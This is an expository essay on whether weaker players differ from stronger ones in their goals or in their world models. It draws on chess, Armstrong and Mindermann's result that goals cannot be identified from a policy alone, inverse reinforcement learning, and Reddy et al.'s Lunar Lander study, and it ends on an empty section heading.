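# Whether differences in skill reflect differences in goals or differences in world models

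## What separates a strong player from a weak one

The weaker of two players may want something other than to win, have a poorer model of the game, look less far ahead, or make mistakes while carrying out a sound plan. Chess is a convenient game for studying these differences because, as Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), it sharply defines both the legal moves and the goal, which is checkmate.

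In *Goal-directedness*, a post about when behaviour counts as the pursuit of a goal, Morgan Rogers compares a strong chess program, Deep Blue, with a far weaker one, Shallow Green. (Deep Blue is named after the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.) Rogers finds at least two differences between them: Deep Blue searches the tree of possible moves more effectively, and it has better criteria for judging the positions it meets there. Rogers also notes that if Shallow Green loses more often than it wins, "it is trying to lose" may fit its record better than "it is trying to win". Hardly anyone would accept that explanation, but saying what is wrong with it takes some work, starting with separating a player into its components.

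### Skill and its measure

Skill is how reliably a player achieves the result a task is scored on, over many attempts, so a grandmaster who loses one game to a blunder is still a strong player.

Chess federations measure a player's strength with an Elo rating, which they calculate from the player's results. The gap between two players' ratings gives each player's expected score in a game, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives a player rated 200 points above her opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76, and the conversion table of the world chess federation (FIDE, 2023) has the same figure.

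These estimates can be off. FIDE's table gives the favourite an expected score of 92 per cent at a gap of exactly 400 points, but ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* found that favourites scored 88.2 per cent in 836 games with that gap. A larger limitation is that ratings don't measure how players choose their moves. Two players with the same results against the same opponents get the same rating, even if one sees very little and the other sees a great deal but doesn't much care about winning.

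### Five parts of a player

The *final goal* is what a player wants for its own sake, such as winning the game. A father who loses on purpose to his small daughter has a different final goal. He gets a weak player's results in those games, but not because he lacks skill at chess.

The *world model* is a player's representation of the task's present state, its rules, and what actions lead to. Rogers gives Shallow Green several faults in its world model. It may lack castling, the special move of king and rook together, and so be unable to consider some legal moves. It may be wrong about where a pawn lands after an en passant capture, and so pass up the capture when it would help. It also stores a small database of endings that it can win, but it distinguishes between its two knights. When it reaches a stored position with the "wrong" knight on the board, it may fail to recognize the position,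 and lose.

*Evaluation* is a player's estimate of how good a position is, made at the point where the player stops looking ahead. Shannon's formula adds 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn and a tenth for each legal move. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total. He offered it as a crude illustration, and remarked that "the stronger the player the better his evaluations". A player who only counts pieces will win a pawn even if that exposes her king.

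*Search* means working out the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. In Shannon's scheme, the player considers each of her moves, finds the reply that would leave her worst off, and picks the move whose worst reply leaves her best off. In his example, her three moves have worst cases of +1, −7 and −6, so she plays the one worth +1. Search fails when it stops too early. For example, White may capture a queen and count herself a queen ahead because she hasn't looked one move further, to where Black takes her queen in return.

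The amount of search is easy to measure, at least for a machine. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives 200 million positions a second for Deep Blue in 1997 and two a second for Kasparov. Their match was still close, so the number of positions searched does not measure skill.

*Execution* is carrying out the chosen action. It fails when a player decides on the right rook move but picks up the other rook, or releases the mouse one square too soon. Chess is designed so that execution matters little, but in tennis or surgery it is a large part of what people mean by skill.

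These parts are hard to separate, especially evaluation and search. Shannon's comparison with the game of Nim shows why. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and there is an exact test for who is winning. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one above the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move has lost against correct play. A player with this test never has to look more than one move ahead, while a player who could search to the end of every line wouldn't need the test, because she would see the results. A good evaluation can therefore replace a lot of search, and vice versa, so two equally strong players may have quite different mixtures of the two.

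### Final and instrumental goals

Chess coaches often mention aims when they explain how a beginner differs from a master. The beginner wants to grab pawns and give check, while the master wants an open file for her rooks and control of the centre. These are *instrumental goals*, which a player wants because she expects them to serve a final goal.

Strong and weak players quite plausibly have different goals in this sense, but it is much less obvious that their final goals differ, since both are trying to win. If the final goal is the same, the difference in instrumental goals must come from something else, most naturally different beliefs about what leads to winning. "She wants the centre" and "she thinks the centre helps her win" then describe the same fact about how a player evaluates positions. So someone who says that masters have better goals may not be disagreeing with someone who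 says that they know more about chess.

A player might also want to win, see that a move is necessary for winning, and still refuse to play it. A review of the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a bare requirement of means-end consistency that rules this out. Someone committed to an objective, for which a particular means is clearly necessary, must either adopt the means or give up the objective. Refusing to do either is a fault in reasoning about what to do, and it can occur without any difference in final goals or knowledge. But the requirement applies only when the means is clearly necessary, and in most chess positions it isn't clear to anyone at the board which move is necessary, so ordinary weak play will rarely be a case of this.

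Players can also come to value instrumental goals for their own sake. Some like attacking so much that they would rather lose a brilliant attack than win a dull endgame, and it is fair to say that their goals differ from those of players who mainly want to win. In a program, instrumental and final goals can be hard to tell apart even when the formula is visible. Shannon included checkmate in his formula by giving the king a value of 200, more than everything else combined. The object of the game and the rules of thumb for achieving it are both represented by coefficients, which differ only in size.

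### Knowing the rules and knowing what follows from them

The claim that the weaker player knows less also has two readings. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, describes two artificial agents about to play chess. One establishes that the other knows the rules and concludes that the other must therefore know whether White can force a win from the starting position. The other agent agrees, and they decide there is no reason to play.

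In principle, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw with best play, because the game is finite and both players can see the whole board. The rules determine which. Shannon imagined a game between two players of unlimited intellect. They draw colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then one of them resigns or offers a draw. He also explained why nobody plays like that. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities, which gives 10^120 variations over a 40-move game. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

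An agent can believe something without knowing everything that follows from it. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) describes agents that have an initial set of beliefs and a process for deriving some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. Two such agents can start from identical rules and end up with very different derived knowledge.

Most adults who play chess badly know the rules but miss some of their consequences, for instance that a particular knight sacrifice leads to mate in four. They may be missing either knowledge or computation. If a player could have worked out the mate from the rules with another ten minutes, she didn't search enough. If a master recognises the pattern at sight and she doesn't, the master has stored a result that she would have to compute, and it is reasonable to say that the master knows more.

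### Policy, reward function and planner

AI researchers often use a coarser division. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person with three objects. The *policy* is the complete rule for which action she takes in each situation. The rule needn't be sensible. Numbering the legal moves and always playing the first, one of Shannon's examples of an extremely poor strategy, still counts as a policy. The *reward function* states a goal formally by giving each state or action a number. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for everything else. The *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, with all its competence and errors. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy.

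In the five-part division, the final goal corresponds to R. The other four parts belong to p, as do instrumental goals, because the planner produces them while choosing a move. This notation makes it easy to ask whether Deep Blue and Shallow Green differ in their planners, their reward functions, or both. But it doesn't distinguish a player with false beliefs from one with true beliefs and no time to think, since both count as having a bad planner. Telling them apart requires the five-part division.

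### The possible answers

The view that weaker players have different goals is more plausible than it first sounds. People play to pass an evening or to please a friend, and thinking hard for four hours is unpleasant. Someone who would rather lose than do it will score fewer points because of that preference.

Those who say that the weaker player knows less can point out that an accurate picture of the game is useful whatever one wants from it, including to the father who needs to lose convincingly. They can also explain how a person improves over ten years without ever wanting to win any more than she did at the start. A stranger version comes from Rogers, who suggests that an observer might one day realise that Shallow Green has been playing expertly all along, at a slightly different game, in which it matters which knight is which and which way it faces. (Its opponents would keep making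 illegal moves, and it would have to be too charitable to object.)

A weaker player may know the same rules as a stronger one, want to win just as much, and evaluate positions the same way, but stop looking ahead two moves earlier. Or she may find the right move but fail to make it. Neither explanation requires a difference in what the players want or what they were taught.

The question may also have no determinate answer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Rogers conjectures that any single component, whether the goal, the world model, or the limits on knowledge or reasoning, can account for whatever a player does if it is made complicated enough. Anyone who holds one of the other four views has to explain why their way of dividing the player into components is better than these alternatives.

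### What depends on the answer

A chess coach has to match the remedy to the reason a pupil is losing. Opening lessons won't help a boy who is only there because his parents signed him up. A pep talk won't help a girl who already wants badly to win but mistakenly thinks that doubled pawns are an asset. Extra time on the clock is unlikely to help her much either, though it may be all that a slow, careful player needs.

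Blame depends on the same distinction. A player who loses on purpose for money is blameworthy in a way that a player who missed a mate in four is not, although the two scoresheets could be identical. Honest limitations are harder to judge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that people undisputedly have limited processing speed and imperfect memory, but that philosophers disagree about how far those facts should shape theories of rationality and moral action. Human games are full of errors by the standard of Shannon's two unlimited intellects, but if the standard allows for a human memory and two hours on the clock, the loser of a particular game may have reasoned as well as anyone could ask.

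For a machine, the answer also affects how one can truthfully describe it. If Shallow Green loses its queen, one observer will say that it wanted to win but overlooked the capture, and another that it has a bad formula and wants nothing. Which of them is right depends partly on whether to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The engineer who has to repair the program faces a more practical version of the choice. A faster computer may be enough if the fault is in the search, but if someone wrote the wrong objective into the program, the extra speed will make it optimize that objective more effectively and still lose.

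## Why moves alone do not reveal the goal

A chess player puts her queen on a square where a pawn can take it. She may want to win and think the sacrifice leads to mate, or she may want to lose and have seen the pawn. An observer can't tell which from the move alone, but could work out her goal if they already knew her beliefs, or something about her beliefs if they already knew her goal.

### Beliefs and desires explain an action together

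In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey set out to measure people's degrees of belief. He assumed that people act in the way they think is most likely to bring about what they desire. If so, every action is evidence about a belief and a desire together, and an observer can keep any view of one by changing their view of the other. Someone convinced that Shallow Green wants to lose can explain its occasional wins by saying it mistook good moves for bad ones.

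Ramsey thought an observer could separate a person's beliefs from her preferences by offering her the right choices, and *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes his method. He looked for a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake and thinks as likely to be true as false. A coin toss will usually do. Suppose she prefers a cake to a book, and the observer offers her either the cake on heads and the book on tails, or the reverse. If she is indifferent between these bets, she must think heads and tails equally likely, since otherwise she would want the cake on the likelier side. The observer learns this belief without learning how much she likes cake. He can then use bets on the coin to measure how strong her preferences are, and use those to measure her other beliefs. But the method requires someone to offer these bets, and a chess player chooses only among chess moves. It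 also assumes that she chooses as Ramsey's theory predicts, which is doubtful when her competence is in dispute.

Even a person's choices among bets may not separate her beliefs from her goals. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a person whose choices among gambles satisfy certain axioms acts as if she had one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities. But the probabilities are unique only if a prize is worth the same to her whatever else happens. Imagine a spectator who is indifferent between a ticket paying £10 if her friend wins and one paying £10 if he loses. She may think the game is even. Or she may give him a 40 per cent chance but value money 1.5 times as much if he wins, which makes the tickets equally attractive because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. Her choices among such tickets cannot show which is true. This is the problem of state-dependent utility. *History-Dependent Recursive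 Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a related problem in decisions made over time, where behaviour may not show whether a factor works through a person's beliefs, her tastes or both.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) tests how well beliefs and utilities can be recovered from choices, using choices for which both were already known. The estimates of both had wide margins of error, and errors in one were correlated with errors in the other, although another parameter of the same model was estimated precisely. The paper claims only that choices under uncertainty carry little information for separating beliefs from utilities, not that separating them is impossible.

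The philosopher Donald Davidson considered a harder version, which he called radical interpretation. The interpreter starts with no dictionary and no knowledge of the speaker's mind, and must work out what the speaker believes, wants and means all at once. Davidson's solution was charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Roughly, the interpreter assumes the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world they share. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains, Davidson held that nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without applying norms of coherence and rationality. The interpreter supplies these norms rather than finding them in the behaviour.

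Charity works well for most of what a weak chess player does. She moves her bishops diagonally, and it would be perverse to deny that she knows how bishops move. But charity works less well when she blunders and loses her queen. An interpreter who insists that she saw the position correctly has to conclude that she wanted to lose the queen, while one who insists that she was sensibly trying to win has to attribute a false belief to her. In 1973 another philosopher, Richard Grandy, proposed that interpreters should instead attribute the attitudes they would have had in the same circumstances. This "principle of humanity" works better for blunders, because everyone who plays chess has overlooked a pawn. It helps less with Shallow Green, because it is hard to imagine being in its circumstances.

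### Every goal fits every game

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the rules of the environment and the player's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Watching more games would teach him nothing more. He still has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function, and any reward function will fit, because he can pair it with a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives.

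They then construct three explanations they call degenerate. The fastest defeat in chess helps illustrate them. White moves the pawn in front of her king's bishop one square, then the pawn in front of her king's knight two squares, and Black's queen checkmates her. The ordinary explanation is that White wanted to win but failed to see that she was opening a diagonal to her own king.

In the *indifferent* explanation, the reward function is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it, so White makes these moves without wanting anything. In the *greedy* explanation, the reward function gives 1 to whatever move the policy makes in each position and 0 to every other move, and the planner takes the move with the highest immediate reward, so White pushed those two pawns because she wanted to. In the *anti-greedy* explanation, the reward function gives −1 to the moves White makes and 0 to the rest,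 and the planner takes the move with the lowest immediate reward, so she made both pawn moves because she hated them.

The same reversal works on sensible explanations. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats a reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p applied to −R gives exactly the same moves as p applied to R. If "White wants to win and misjudges positions" fits her games, so does "White wants to lose, picks the moves she thinks are worst for losing, and misjudges positions in the same way". A player who loses 70 of 100 games and draws none may have wanted to win and failed 70 times, or wanted to lose and failed 30 times. Both explanations require some incompetence, because a capable player who wanted to lose could have given away her pieces in the other 30 games too.

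This would matter to anyone who tried to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) about acting without knowing the right reward function. For any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which his shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

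One objection is that the degenerate explanations are contrived, and that a preference for simple explanations should rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

Running a compatible planner on its reward function yields the policy, and that takes only one more short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with a few short instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever move the policy makes", so none of them can be much more complex than the policy. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish wanting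 to win from wanting to lose either.

These results hold for any programming language that expresses the few instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the code for the sensible explanation is just "0" and the code for every other explanation is enormously long. They also admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't favor the sensible explanation.

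Their further claim, that the explanation people would endorse is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. They argue that a sensible account of human irrationality contains a lot of detail that the policy doesn't supply. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias has to include its size and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and one person may change her mind about what is rational.

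It isn't obvious that this conjecture carries over from people to chess programs. Shallow Green's policy covers too many positions to list, and its shortest description is probably close to its own source code, which searches for good positions and aims at mate. In that case the sensible explanation is about as short as the policy. So are the degenerate ones, which contain the same code because the only practical way to compute "a reward for whatever move Shallow Green makes" is to run Shallow Green. One could argue that the degenerate explanations still contain the goal of winning under another label. That may be a good reason to prefer the sensible explanation, but it doesn't make the sensible explanation shorter.

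### Noise, motivation and belief in a single rule

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually avoid these extremes by assuming a particular kind of imperfect player. In the commonest model, the probability of a move depends on its value to the player:

P(move) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here β is *choice sharpness*. At β = 0 the player picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the move she values most.

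Suppose that a position has three moves, with winning chances of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30, and that the player values a win at 1 and any other result at 0. With β = 10 she chooses them about 71, 26 and 4 per cent of the time (101 in total because of rounding), and with β = 5 about 55, 33 and 12 per cent. A less sharp player, with a lower β, therefore makes more mistakes, but lower sharpness is only one way to produce the second pattern.

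| Player | β | Worth of a win | Winning chances she believes in | How often she picks each move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 1 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 | 71, 26, 4 |
| Noisy | 5 | 1 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 | 55, 33, 12 |
| Half-hearted | 10 | ½ | 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 | 55, 33, 12 |
| Mistaken | 10 | 1 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 | 55, 33, 12 |
| Mistaken, and trying to lose | 10 | −1 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 | 55, 33, 12 |

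The four weaker players choose each move with exactly the same probability. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of any two moves equals β × (worth of a win) × (difference in believed winning chance). For the first two moves, that product is 1 for the strong player and 0.5 for each of the others. We can infer the product from the moves, but not its individual factors. We can't tell the four weaker players apart by their results either, because each chooses moves with an average true winning chance of 0.53, against 0.56 for the strong player.

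Recent work on inferring rewards treats part of this ambiguity as routine. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if a demonstrator's sharpness differs from what the observer assumes, the demonstrator behaves exactly like one with the assumed sharpness and a rescaled reward. An observer who assumes β = 10 will therefore mistake the noisy player for the half-hearted one.

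Researchers even disagree about what the randomness represents. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the traditions that use this rule. Economists usually assume that a person always takes her best option and only looks random because the observer can't see everything she cares about. One line of work in machine learning treats the randomness as error in optimising, and another gives the agent a direct preference for varying its choices. If a player takes the second-best move a third of the time, researchers could explain it as a mistake or as the result of an unobserved reason, such as enjoying an odd position, and still use the same formula for that single choice.

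### Running the rule backwards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000, though economists had already been doing something very similar for over a decade. In a common version, a programmer lists features that a player might care about, such as captures, checks and wins, and gives each a provisional weight. The program computes how a noisily rational player with those weights would behave. If the real player gives check more often than the simulated one, the program raises the weight on checks. It keeps adjusting the weights until the simulated player's totals for each feature match the real player's.

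The method can be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers mostly know the roads they use and want to arrive, so it does little harm to assume that they choose rationally, with some random error.

The method is less suited to a beginner who gives pointless checks. It assumes she knows what checks achieve, so it has to attribute the extra ones to a liking for checks, when she may just think that checks win games. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns more generally that if the model leaves out part of a person's situation, the reward function it learns can absorb that person's beliefs and constraints. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just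 Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise notes that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the agent's own. If an observer used this method on a beginner and a master, his assumption that both know what checks achieve could easily lead him to report that they have different goals.

Several reward functions remain possible even with a correct model of the player. Suppose a player wants only to win, and we add a points system. With each move, she gains points for an expected gain in material or loses points for an expected loss, and she hands back her balance at the end of the game. Ignoring any preference for earlier rewards, the points cancel on average over a whole game, so they don't change any of her choices. Someone who cares about material in this way plays the same chess as someone who cares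 only about the result, which makes it hard to tell a final goal from an instrumental one by watching. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that even an observer who knows how the environment works, and has any amount of data, can determine the reward from behaviour only up to adjustments of this kind.

Rawat and Rust also compare how much must be inferred with how much is observed. By their formula, in a toy game with ten positions and three moves in each, the observed policy contains 20 free numbers. The goal, the beliefs about what moves lead to, and the player's patience, which must be inferred, together contain 321.

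### The wasp and the sugar trap

Failure can look like a strange desire outside chess too. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. "It wants sugar" explains this reasonably well, but "it wants to be in the trap" scores better on ordinary measures of accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity. Rogers takes it as obvious that wasps don't want to be trapped, and looks for a form of explanation that gets this right.

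The proposal is to build each explanation in layers, starting from perfect rationality and adding departures from it. The bottom layer is the observer's own model of the world, in which the trap is hard to escape. The next is the model attributed to the wasp, which overestimates its chances of flying out again. The layers above that are the goal of bringing food back to the nest, the limits on what the wasp knows about its present situation, and the limits on its reasoning. The wasp's false belief about escaping can explain why it enters the trap, so the explanation doesn't need to give it an absurd goal.

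Rogers gives a similar example. An animal can't tell poisonous berries, worth −100 to it, from sweet ones, worth +2. If more than about one plant in fifty is poisonous, the animal does best to avoid both kinds. An observer who can tell the berries apart might think the animal dislikes sweet ones, when it only fails to recognise them.

Rogers conjectures that an agent's goals, reasoning, world model or limited knowledge could each explain all of its behavior, even with the other three kept as simple as possible. This has been proved for goals. Rogers credits the general proof to Rohin Shah, and a simple version gives the agent a goal that rewards only the exact path it took. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument more or less establishes the claim for reasoning. The claims about the world model and limited knowledge remain conjectures, and Rogers says they aren't yet stated precisely enough to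 prove.

The world-model part looks plausible for a single position. In the table, an observer can match any set of choice frequencies by adjusting the believed winning chances, as long as β is high enough to keep those chances between 0 and 1. It is harder to judge over a whole game, because beliefs about one position should fit with beliefs about the positions it leads to. A player who blundered in thirty different ways would need a very strange idea of chess for every blunder to be correct given her beliefs. There are trivial ways to construct such a model, such as treating all positions as the same, but then every move is as good as any other and the explanation predicts nothing. Rogers wants a version that still predicts her moves.

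### Assuming that the player is rational

People constantly judge each other's goals, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They argue that observation alone can't supply them, but they don't conclude that judging other people's goals is hopeless.

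Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. This assumption resembles Davidson's principle of correspondence, and it makes inferring goals from choices much easier. But in a study of weak chess players, it is close to assuming the answer, since it rules out the possibility that they lose because their beliefs are false.

Assuming too much competence can also limit what an observer learns from a player's moves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can infer only which action this learner prefers in each state. A master who always plays the best move never shows how much worse she thinks the others are, but a noisy player does, because she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Under the exponential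 rule, the paper gives guarantees on how accurately an observer can recover such a player's reward function. But it also notes that the rule describes limited rationality poorly. To follow it exactly, a player would have to know the value of every move perfectly and then choose partly at random, whereas weak players misjudge what moves are worth.

A more cautious approach estimates the goal and the errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing games over several rounds. The method allows for imprecise choices, a habit of repeating actions, planning only one step ahead, and occasional lapses. Different combinations of preferences and errors can still explain the same choices, so the method reports how uncertain its estimates are.

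### Watching the player in more tasks

Observing more positions can rule out some rival explanations. Suppose the mistaken player in the table had only overrated two knight moves. In a position with the same three winning chances but no knights, her beliefs would be right and she would go back to choosing the moves 71, 26 and 4 per cent of the time, while the noisy player would stay at 55, 33 and 12. But if she underestimates every difference between moves by half in every position, her move frequencies will always match the noisy player's.

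Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an observer can identify a reward function, up to a constant, by watching an agent in two environments that work differently enough. For example, the refundable payments for material cancel only under the rules and against the opponents they were calculated for, so changing either can reveal whether the player cared about them.

Watching a player with different people can also help reveal her goal. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that seeing a player respond to one fixed strategy may not determine her reward function, even well enough to predict her responses to other strategies. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that a person's own rewards remain ambiguous unless the observer sees him interact in several groups, even if the observer knows how altruistic he is.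 If the observer does see him in several groups, not knowing his level of altruism adds no further ambiguity. For the father who loses to his daughter on purpose, it would therefore help to watch him play at his chess club too.

All these results assume some known link between what agents want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises when that link is unknown. Observing an agent on more tasks does not necessarily solve it, because a planner that ignores its reward function will ignore it on every task.

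### Tasks whose goal is known

An observer can sometimes infer a player's beliefs by taking the goal as given. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), which assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, the researchers could then identify what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Few people would dispute that professionals want to win, but an observer couldn't establish that from the serves alone.

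*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several uses of this approach. One earlier study used the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable to estimate people's driving expertise. Others have inferred how people think a task works, for example with players of the video game Lunar Lander. An observer can then use what he learns about a person in these tasks to interpret her behaviour in a task where her goal is unknown. He has to assume that she makes decisions the same way in both, and according to the paper, inferences about rewards can be very brittle when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong.

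Knowing the goal rules out the half-hearted player and the player trying to lose, but a bad move could still come from noise or from mistaken beliefs. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) examines these two explanations in experiments where people chose between two cages and earned a known reward for a correct choice. It shows that an observer can identify people's beliefs despite the noise if the experiment includes cases where one answer is almost certain from the start. Errors in those cases can hardly come from false beliefs, so they measure the noise. The chess equivalent would be to include positions with an obvious mate in one. According to the paper, very noisy choices can still make it hard in practice to recognise a person whose beliefs are correct.

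Knowing a player's goal also does not guarantee a complete picture of their world model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats world models as only partly identifiable from behaviour. It instead examines which actions an agent might take in a new situation, given all the models that fit its past behaviour.

### Evidence other than moves

An observer can change the stakes to see whether a player starts trying harder, or he can ask her what she thinks. Her answers may be insincere or mistaken, but *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to check them. If a player acts on her stated beliefs, then once the observer takes them into account, her choices should carry no further information about the truth. If she says that two positions are both even, yet regularly attacks in the one that is winning and defends in the one that is losing, she is acting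 on something she hasn't stated. The test works for any utility function, so the observer doesn't need to know her goal first, and it allows for noisy choices. It can show that her stated beliefs are not the ones behind her moves, but it doesn't show what she wants.

The remaining possibility is to look at how the player reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations. Suppose that Alice is a program whose code the observer can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from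 Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. The code seems to settle whether she wants to win money or flatter Bob.

It does so only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. A programmer could have given it any name, and a human brain has no labels. Researchers who look for goals inside a chess-playing neural network have the same problem. They must establish what the network's internal activity represents before they can use it to explain a move.

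## Skill as a more accurate model of the world

A weak player may choose sensibly given her beliefs and lose because those beliefs are false. Similarly, a driver who skids on an icy road wanted to stay on it, and she may have picked a speed that would have been safe if the road had as much grip as she expected. If all weak play were like this, players would differ in skill only because some have more accurate world models, and a coach would only have to correct false beliefs.

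Moves alone can't confirm this, so researchers who want to measure a player's beliefs often start with tasks whose goal they already know.

### Inferring the physics a player believes in

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for tasks of this kind, such as steering a dot to a target. The method searches for the physics under which the player's key presses would make sense. A program can normally learn how a system behaves from records of what followed each action, but those records are little help here because the player acted on what she expected to happen, which may not be what happened.

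Reddy and colleagues assume that she follows the exponential rule, with values Q that she works out in her own imagined version of the task:

Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] over the next states s′ that T predicts

Here, s is the present state, a is an action, and T is her internal model, which gives the probability of each next state s′. R is the known reward, γ discounts later rewards, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. The program adjusts T to make her recorded actions as probable as possible, while keeping Q and T consistent with the equation.

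With only one task, the method has a trivial solution. If a player always steers towards the same target, a model in which every key leads straight to the target explains whatever she pressed. Reddy and colleagues mainly avoid this by recording her on several targets, because the same beliefs about the physics then have to fit her behavior on all of them. They can also restrict T to outcomes that some real action could produce, which limits her possible errors to ones like mistaking one button for another.

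Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players whose false beliefs they had chosen. One player believed that the arrow keys set the speed of a point with no inertia, when they really set its acceleration, so it kept overshooting the target or running off the screen. The program correctly inferred this belief. In another test, simulated players had the keys of a small grid world scrambled, so that "left" might move them down. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from their play when it assumed that the players knew the real physics, but inferred accurate rewards when given the estimated beliefs.

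With an estimate of T, a program can also help a player without knowing what she wants. It infers what she expected her key press to do, then takes the action that would actually come closest to that effect.

### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested this kind of help on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

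Without help, people often crashed, and they seemed to underestimate gravity. The program found that their actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower version of the game with smaller forces. When it translated their key presses from that version into the real game, their rate of successful landings rose significantly and their crash rate fell significantly (p < 0.0001 for both).

The questionnaire answers fit the idea that people had been acting on false expectations. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 with help. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which wasn't a statistically significant change. So people mostly thought the unassisted game had registered their key presses, but that the presses hadn't done what they intended. Agreement with "I understood how to complete the task"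 was 6.42 even without help, so confusion about the objective is unlikely to explain the crashes.

Slow reactions might explain some of them, though. The help cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. A slower craft would also be easier for someone who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't react fast enough, and that person's late actions may look much like those of someone who expected the craft to move more slowly. The study compared help only with no help. It would have needed a third condition, such as slowing the craft without interpreting players' intentions, to distinguish slow reactions from a mistaken model of the physics.

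The method can also find only the beliefs it was set up to look for. The internal models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need better ways of ruling out spurious solutions. For Lunar Lander, the program chose among 100 random settings of the game's physics, and game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters. If a player had thought that the thrusters worked only near the ground, the program would still have attributed to them a belief about game speed.

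Reddy and colleagues also supplied the goals. The method could in principle work without them, but the researchers found that leaving them out usually made the beliefs too hard to recover.

They also offer an alternative explanation, that people may know the real physics but lack the mental resources to plan with it, and so plan with a simplified version. Such a player would press the same keys as one with false beliefs. She might describe the physics correctly if asked and still keep crashing.

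### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

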